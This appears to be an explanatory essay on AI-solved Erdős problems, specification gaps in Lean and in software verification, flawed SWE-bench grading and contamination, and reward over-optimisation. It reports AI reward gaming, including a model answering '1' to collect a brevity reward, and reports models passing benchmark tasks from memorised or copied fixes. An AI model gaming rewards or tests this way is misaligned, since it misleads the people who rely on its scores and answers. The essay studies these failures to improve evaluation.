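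The 2025 counts are now mainly of historical interest because AI has become much better at mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous and widely studied problem.

### Erdős-75

A short or trivial solution is a useful warning that a statement may be wrong. Aletheia's correct solution to problem 75 gave no such warning, because the problem as written was not trivial.

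The problem concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. As stated on the website, the problem was whether some graph needs $\aleph_1$ colours, the next size of infinity after that of the whole numbers, even though its finite parts are loosely connected. Specifically, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, any sufficiently large finite part with $n$ points had to contain more than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ points with no lines between them.

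Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides a graph that needs $\aleph_1$ colours, but in which any large part with $n$ points needs at most $\log_2\log_2 n + 3$. Points of the same colour have no links among them, and the commonest colour covers at least

$$\frac{n}{\log_2\log_2 n + 3}$$

points. For large $n$ this is more than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, because the double logarithm grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Another of the company's models answered a stronger version of the question, although people had to repair one step by adding an assumption about infinite sets.

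When the team consulted outside experts, it learned that the website had the wrong problem. Bloom had accurately copied a misstatement by Erdős in a 1995 paper. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and in another 1995 paper. Feng and colleagues' corrected form of the stronger question also requires the whole graph to have only $\aleph_1$ points. The model's graph for the stronger question had more, so its proof did not answer the corrected version.

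The team said it would propose new wording for the 50 misread problems and sent its results to Bloom, who updated the site. The team found that checking whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended question took longer than checking the mathematics.

### Erdős-124

A dispute about another Erdős problem had begun a few days before the DeepMind experiment. On 30 November 2025, mathematicians were discussing a solution to problem 124 by Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic. Aristotle had written the proof in Lean, so nobody doubted that it was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev as announcing that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

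The version that Aristotle solved has a short proof. The problem starts with whole numbers $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ greater than 2 for which the fractions $1/(d_i - 1)$ add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, and their powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The question is whether every large number is a sum of entries from such a list, with each entry used at most once.

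Suppose the next entry is $x$. The powers of $d_i$ already on the list add up to at least $(x-1)/(d_i-1)$, by the usual formula for a sum of powers. All the earlier entries together therefore add up to at least

$$\sum_i \frac{x-1}{d_i-1} \ge x-1$$

If the earlier entries can make every number up to their total, adding $x$ leaves no gap. Since the list starts with 1, it can make every whole number.

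Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder question in 1996. Their version omits the first few powers of each number, including 1, from the list. The powers of 3, 4 and 7 then cannot make 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the argument above fails at its first step. The numbers also must not have a common factor, because every sum would otherwise have it too. Erdős posed the problem without these restrictions in two collections published in 1997.

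Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, had described the Lean statement as faithful to the conjecture on Bloom's page. That was reasonable, because the page itself included the easier question. Alexeev later agreed that the AI had solved "a" version of the problem and not "the" version.

In the forum thread that Nguyễn (2025) opened under the title *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Bloom wrote that Erdős might have known the easy solution and miswritten the problem in 1997. But Bloom saw weak evidence against this, since the 1996 paper did not mention the easy solution, and its four authors would probably have included it if they had noticed it. Nobody can now ask Erdős which version he meant. Bloom also noted that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody tries to solve it.

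Bloom planned to keep the problem open, add the missing condition to the main statement and record that the easier version had been solved. This differs from monster-barring, in which someone invents a condition to exclude an awkward result. Bloom would also be changing a statement after someone had settled it, but the harder version was already in print. Alexeev was equally happy with a separate, linked entry for each version, which would have made the history clearer.

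Part of Bloom's job had always been to work out the most sensible version of a problem when Erdős wrote ambiguously, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. A casual reader can tolerate some ambiguity, but an AI company that wants to count solved problems needs a definite statement.

### Fixing the statements in Lean

Lean requires its users to define every term precisely, but they can still choose the wrong definition. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe how they tried to finalize the statements of 68 conjectures before any AI attempted them. All 68 were open in August 2026, and each task is to prove or disprove one of them in Lean.

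They took 50 statements from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. If the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that best represented it. Software translated the other 18 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom compared each translation with the original. When Erdős's wording was ambiguous, Bloom chose the question closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

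Some problems were questions rather than statements that can be proved or disproved, so they had to be reworded for the benchmark. One asks how many colours are needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, unless it depends on the axioms of mathematics, so the benchmark has three conjectures, one for each number.

A program called Comparator then accepts a submission only if the theorem and every definition it relies on are identical to the trusted copy. Without this check, an AI could prove Euler's formula by defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies it, and Lean would accept the proof. Comparator also rechecks the proof from scratch and rejects unauthorised axioms, but it cannot check whether Bloom chose the right question.

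In the main test, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. With further attempts and more money, Astra resolved five. Among them was problem 1, a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem" and that Astra proved false.

Wording affects such counts even when the statements are in Lean. In May 2026, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems written in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these were nine statements covering seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. The answer to Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share keeps fluctuating as more numbers are counted, so mathematicians also define an upper density, the highest level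 it keeps returning to, and a lower density, the lowest. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower-density version is still open.

Stating problems in Lean also limits what a benchmark can cover. In the same forum thread, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem which says that two quantities are equal. At the time, Lean's library defined neither quantity.

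### Proofs about software

Programmers can use Lean and similar tools to prove that a program satisfies a specification. Such a proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the inputs somebody tested. The guarantee depends on the specification, on assumptions about the computer and other software, and on the proof checker.

An incomplete specification can mislead. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Because neither requirement concerns speed, a program too slow to use could still be proved correct.

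In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three were distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or process requests, even if messages are delayed or machines fail. In "An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems", they reported 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results:

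| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no mistakes in the protocols that the developers had verified. This is good evidence for verification, because protocols for distributed systems are hard to get right. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions in K, such as the assumption that the network never delivers the same message twice. The specification errors were fewer but harder to notice. One specification did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. The program did this anyway, but a program that carried out the request twice could also have been proved correct.

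Ordinary tests may not reveal such omissions. In the late 1990s, Andre Wong and Marsha Chechik built a formal model of a messaging system at the telecoms company Nortel, working from an 80-page specification in English. Writing the model revealed problems in the document. Tests derived from the specification had the same omissions, because a tester who relies on the document has no reason to test a situation it leaves out. Passing such tests shows that the program agrees with the specification, but not that either is complete.

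Fonseca and colleagues recommended testing the specification, for example by breaking the program on purpose and checking that the proof fails. They also built a toolkit to find bugs at the boundary between verified and unverified code. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### AI-written proofs for 123 libraries

Verification used to take too much work for most software. It took about 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

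The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running small test programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can try only a tiny fraction of all inputs. There are about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ ten-byte inputs alone, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned these tests into theorems covering 239 test programs and every input smaller than 64 MB. Each theorem states that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and sometimes had to fix the code before it could complete a proof.

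Memory errors are a common way for attackers to take over a computer, so these are valuable guarantees. They are also limited:

- **Correct results.** A program that reads images could turn every photograph into a black square and still finish normally, unless the test included a check for that.
- **Untested code.** The theorem covers a library only as far as the test program uses it, and another application may call functions that the test never reaches.
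- **Other computers.** The proofs concern code for RISC-V, a type of processor, in a mathematical model of that processor and Linux. Most laptops and phones use other processors, which run different compiled code.
- **Parallel work and leaks.** The test programs do one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover errors that arise when several tasks interfere with each other. Nor does finishing normally prevent a program from revealing a secret through its timing.

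Using existing tests saved the team from writing a separate specification for every library. "Does not crash" means much the same for an image reader as for a database, and a reviewer can understand it without knowing how either works. The disadvantage, as at Nortel, is that the proofs don't cover anything the tests leave out. To prove that a library works correctly, someone would have to specify what it should do.

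### Reading the statement

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of 13 million lines, which Claude wrote in 11 days. Reading it at one line a second would take five months without a break, so nobody can review a proof of this size line by line. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A reader who trusts Lean needs to check only that line and the definitions behind it.

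People therefore increasingly check statements and leave the proofs to the computer. When news of Aristotle's solution spread, Buzzard first asked in Nguyễn's thread for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Checking a statement is much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean. It is harder for software, where a full specification may run to many pages and the people who know what users want may not be able to read it.

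AI can also help find bad statements. Joseph Myers suggested in the same thread that developers run their systems on the entire Formal Conjectures library and report every wrongly formalised statement they find, along with their successes and failures. Experts could then start by checking the statements with unexpectedly easy proofs. Erdős's easier version of problem 124 had been in print for 28 years, and mathematicians noticed how easy it was only after Aristotle solved it within hours.

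## Coding benchmarks for AI that graded wrongly

AI developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded by a program, to measure how well their models write software. Companies consult the scores when choosing tools, and OpenAI uses them when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The standard benchmark for several years was SWE-bench (SWE stands for "software engineering"). Its specification is a set of tests hidden from the model, whereas anyone can read a theorem statement in Lean and notice that it is wrong.

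### From bug report to graded task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built their tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user who finds a fault there reports it in an "issue". A programmer who fixes it submits a "pull request" with the changed code and often some new tests, which are short programs that check how the software behaves. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

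1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the tests.
3. They ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept the task if at least one test failed before and passed afterwards.

This left 2,294 tasks. In each, the model receives the issue and the old code and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader runs the tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether everything else still works. The patch must pass all of them. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

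Hiding the tests keeps a model from writing code that merely satisfies them. But a programmer who already knew the fix wrote those tests to confirm that it worked, not to judge other people's fixes. They can therefore be too strict and fail some correct patches, or too lenient and pass some wrong ones. In 60% of the tasks, only one test distinguishes the repaired code from the broken code.

### SWE-bench Verified

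OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench released a filtered version of the benchmark in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem, 68.3% in all, and chose the final 500 from the roughly 540 remaining.

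One issue in the original benchmark reported that a library ignored an option called `copy`. The hidden test required the library to warn users, in exact words, that the option was obsolete. A model had almost no chance of guessing the wording, which the project's developers had agreed on while discussing the pull request.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the filtered version, SWE-bench Verified. The filtered version had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed impossible ones.

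### The audit of 138 tasks

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
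| Narrow tests, which insist on one particular way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour that the description never mentions | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. The issue asks for a program that draws diagrams of Python code to take account of type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. The issue does not mention that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests have checked anything.

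The tests for the task sympy-18199 cover three faults, but its issue describes only one. The issue concerns a function that solves equations such as $x^5 = 289$ in arithmetic modulo 17, where only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The function missed the solution zero, which is valid because 289 is 17 × 17 and leaves no remainder. The pull request also fixed two faults reported in other issues. Models often corrected the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two faults.

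The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because its model often failed them. Unfair tests make such failures more likely, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. If all the other tasks were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of Verified. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated 5 to 10%. They extrapolated from 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, 14 of which they judged invalid. Epoch AI still gives that estimate on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

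Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks. They asked two AI models from rival companies whether every reasonable fix would pass the tests, and counted a task as too strict only if both answers were no. By this measure, 23% of the tasks were too strict. On tasks that people had already classified, the method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. The estimates differ partly because reviewers have to decide what a competent programmer could have guessed.

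OpenAI's audit also provided little evidence of how many tasks had tests lenient enough to accept wrong solutions. It examined tasks that models had failed, and tasks with lenient tests rarely appear among those.

### Contamination

OpenAI's other reason for giving up Verified was contamination, which means a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers during training. SWE-bench is especially exposed to this because its issues, fixes and tests are public, and developers train their models on public code.

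Contamination makes narrow tests worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

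To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answer and 15 turns to find a prompt that would make the other model reproduce it, while a separate AI judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one task's fix, including its line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

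Tests for memorization need a baseline, because models can also guess correctly. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on code from outside it. Even when a model recalls a benchmark's contents, that doesn't prove that memory raised its score.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested that by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. The scores of four models on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, the researchers also applied it to tasks created after the models' release, and those scores held steady. This is good evidence that familiarity had inflated the Verified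 scores, although none of the four models was among the strongest available.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues had tried to prevent both problems in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). They took public code only from projects with "copyleft" licences, which discourage companies from using the code in commercial products, hoping this would keep it out of training data. They published 731 tasks, held back another 858, and made 276 more from code bought from start-ups. To avoid narrow tests, they added a list of requirements to each issue and named any functions the tests would call. That addition would have made the pylint task fair. The benchmark spread quickly, and the Center for AI Safety adopted it for its public dashboard (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

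The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited them too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter screened the 731 tasks, using the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately:

- AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, repeating the process several times, and a researcher made the final decision. They classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
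- Five experienced engineers judged each task. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were flawed and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in depth, so the estimate leaves out any flaws that the filter missed.

The repair had failed partly because many tests still enforced details that the longer descriptions left out. The added text also created new errors. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description calls for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

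### Strict and lenient errors

An independent reviewer had warned against Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it. The reviewer had audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that the most common fault was lenient tests. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. The reviewer suspected that Scale had accepted any change that touched a test file, even if it added no new test. Some tests were wrong. One passed only if the operator "is not one of" behaved like "is one of", because the project's programmers had made that mistake and only corrected it later.

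OpenAI found fewer lenient tests. Its engineers judged them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and its agents in 4.1%. The filter may partly explain these lower figures, because it relied in part on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests let wrong solutions pass.

The two errors push scores in opposite directions. Suppose a model writes correct patches for a share $q$ of the tasks, the tests fail a share $a$ of correct patches, and they pass a share $b$ of wrong ones. Then

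$$\text{score} = q(1-a) + (1-q)\,b$$

The first term is what strict tests leave of the correct patches, and the second is what lenient tests add from the wrong ones. With error rates of 20%, three models would score as follows:

| Patches that are really correct | Strict errors only | Lenient errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 28% | 26% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 72% | 92% | 74% |

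Strict tests lower strong models' scores the most, because those models write more correct patches that can be wrongly rejected. Lenient tests raise weak models' scores the most. With both errors, the middle model's score happens to be right, but the gap between the best and the worst shrinks from 80 points to 48. The formula may also explain why strict tests mattered more as models improved, since a model that solved 2% of the tasks could lose at most 2 points to them.

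Researchers have measured both errors on the patches of the top 30 systems on Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests, which rejected 19.78% of the patches that the original tests had accepted. One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. The stronger tests lowered scores by 14.6 percentage points on average, and by 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks.

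To estimate the effect of overly strict tests, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests they considered too strict, and 61% of 2,186 failed patches then passed. The typical system would gain 45 of the 500 tasks, or 9 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because looser tests also let wrong patches pass. When they deliberately loosened tests that seemed fine, 29% of failed patches passed. On Verified, lenient tests seem to have raised the leading systems' scores by more than strict tests lowered them. An audit of failed patches could not have shown this. Correcting lenient tests can also make them too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise them.

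### An auditor with a stake in the result

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, run in the company's Codex tool, scored 31 on Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests in an index by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a benchmark called DeepSWE because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. GPT-5.5's overall score then rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in the week it released its next model.

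Another critic of Pro, the company Datacurve, also had an interest, since it makes DeepSWE. Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

An audit can favour the auditor even if it judges every task correctly. If a developer examines only the tasks its own model fails and removes the unfair ones, its model's score rises, while unfair tasks that only rival models fail stay in the benchmark. OpenAI's choice of tasks for the Verified audit was open to this objection, although the company was rejecting a benchmark it had helped create.

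Published labels for each task would let outsiders rescore every model without the disputed tasks. OpenAI released all its reviewers' labels in 2024, and Aggarwal and Hu used them to check their AI judges. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its 2026 findings without the labels. Outsiders have still tested the overall claim with their own methods. Aggarwal and Hu used their AI judges to find overly strict tests in 35% of Pro's public tasks, and the quality check in *SWEPatchTest* (2026) kept only 461 of the 731 public tasks.

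The best confirmation of the flaws OpenAI reported comes from Pro's own makers, who had an interest in defending the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), most of them at Scale AI, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Not all of these tasks had the kind of flaw OpenAI reported, since 228 of the repairs mainly concerned the grading software or the computer environment. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, so the repairs did not put OpenAI's models ahead of Anthropic's. The comparison isn't perfectly neutral, because the team looked for unfair failures by running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so flaws that affect other models may remain.

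### Maintainers, private tasks and audit trails

Dan and colleagues generally corrected the descriptions and left the hidden tests alone. For each correction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a fix from the corrected description, and they kept the correction only if that fix passed the tests. This directly checks that the description contains what the tests require. But the best systems now solve nearly every task, so the repaired benchmark can no longer rank them.

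Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects apply. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, review patches that had passed SWE-bench's grader. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in October, therefore has maintainers write the grading criteria. More than 20 maintainers took part, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers often found edge cases that the original fix had missed. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5%.

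Some of these criteria resemble the wide tests that OpenAI objected to. If the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model is supposed to fix both. Cognition argues that a careful programmer would infer this from the instructions and the code, whereas nothing in the sympy issue pointed to the other two faults. The distinction is reasonable, but users have to trust the maintainers to draw it well. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came third on the previous version and sixth of eight on this one, so the new criteria do not appear to favour it.

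New or private tasks address contamination instead. Epoch AI reports that Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the fixes to the projects concerned, and that the graders check what the code does, not how it is written. Pro's tasks from start-ups' code are fully private. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of Pro's public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, though the start-ups' code may have been harder. However, outsiders cannot check private tasks for bad tests. Ganhotra makes this complaint about the internal benchmarks that now appear in product launches, such as one on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing the tasks.

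Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail recording how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and how the makers checked for leaks. The trail would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic has done something similar by excluding tasks that showed signs of memorisation from its headline scores. Many benchmarks lack even basic records. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the original SWE-bench paper did not identify the version of the benchmark or of the grader.

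An audit trail takes less work than having a maintainer spend 40 hours on each task, but it only measures the faults without fixing them. Publishing one also makes it harder to keep the tasks private, because explaining why a task is unfair can reveal its answer. Pro's original design allows a compromise in which its makers could publish a full audit of the public tasks and use the 858 similar ones they held back to check whether a model does much better on the public tasks, which it may have seen.

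## Limiting how hard an AI system optimises an imperfect reward

Developers who train an AI system on a faulty reward can keep the reward and limit how hard the system optimises it. This is a form of containment, unlike repairing a faulty benchmark's tasks one at a time. The limit is useful because optimising an imperfect reward a little usually helps, while optimising it much harder can undo the gain.

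### The incomplete-proxy theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and relies on a machine whose reward includes fewer than $L$ of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the scores on these four goals. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

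Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. As the machine shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. The reward keeps rising after that, until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two scores fall to 0. Utility is then 14.1, less than at the start.

The loss is small here because pushing a score below zero frees no more attention. The theorem covers worlds in which an ignored attribute can fall much further. In such a world, optimising any fixed incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any level, however low. The theorem assumes that:

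- the person always prefers more of every attribute, and more of any attribute uses more resources;
- the reward rises with every attribute it mentions, ignores at least one, and never changes;
- the machine keeps going until the reward is as high as resources allow;
- a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns;
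- at least one ignored attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage.

The proof starts with any level of utility and the group of possible states of the world that reach it. One state in this group has the highest reward. Taking a little of an attribute that the reward omits away from that state, and spending the freed resources on an attribute that the reward includes, raises the reward. The new state has a higher reward than any in the group, so it must lie outside the group, where utility is below the chosen level. A machine maximising the reward would choose it over every state in the group.

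This argument applies to any optimisation algorithm, but it does not show when utility starts to fall. In the website example, the first part of the optimisation was useful.

### Two escapes from the theorem

The harm disappears if the machine leaves the unmentioned attributes as they are. If the reward also values the mentioned attributes correctly, every increase in reward increases utility. This is difficult to achieve because developers would have to protect attributes they have not listed and may not have thought of.

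The other solution is to keep updating the reward. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and either gives the machine a new reward or switches it off. Updates alone don't guarantee a good outcome, because a machine could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the next check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and never obstructs the person. They also assume that the person rewards whichever attributes matter most at that moment. Under these assumptions, each round improves utility until the most important attributes matter equally. People can obstruct updates too, as with the proposed freeze of the utility factor for plug-in hybrids.

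A developer might instead add rewards for the missing attributes, but summing rewards can backfire. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for short answers. When asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, a model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered just "1", although the correct answer is 4.

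Suppose a careful attempt is right 90% of the time but always too long to earn the reward for brevity. It earns 0.9 on average, while a short guess reliably earns 1 even when it is wrong. In the experiments, giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked much better. One model then solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when the two rewards were simply added, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training for correctness alone.

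### The over-optimisation curve

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is a proxy for what people want. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured what happens when a system optimises a reward model too hard.

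In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's behaviour has moved from that of the starting model. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the new model gives answer $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability for the starting model, then

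$$\text{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The KL divergence is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, the gain in true quality, as judged by the gold model, followed

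$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve was $d\,(a - b\log d)$ instead. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

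These experiments used GPT-3-era models and measured the gap between a small reward model and a large one. They left out another source of error, which is that people's choices between answers can differ from what they want. For example, a labeller may prefer an answer that only looks right.

Some developers train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline with this method, and the curve for reinforcement learning fits it too. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the decline.

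Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. In their model, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, developers have $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all possible answers suits a given question. Then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\text{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

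More optimisation cannot help beyond a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$, and doubling the data raises this limit by only about 0.7. For best-of-$n$, the number of answers worth generating therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in the best gain for the smallest reward model. A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, so the data support steeply diminishing returns more clearly than the exact formula. The theory gives an upper limit on the gain for a developer who makes ideal use of the comparisons. This explains why gains stop, but not why they can reverse when a system is optimised too hard against a real reward model.

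### KL penalties and early stopping

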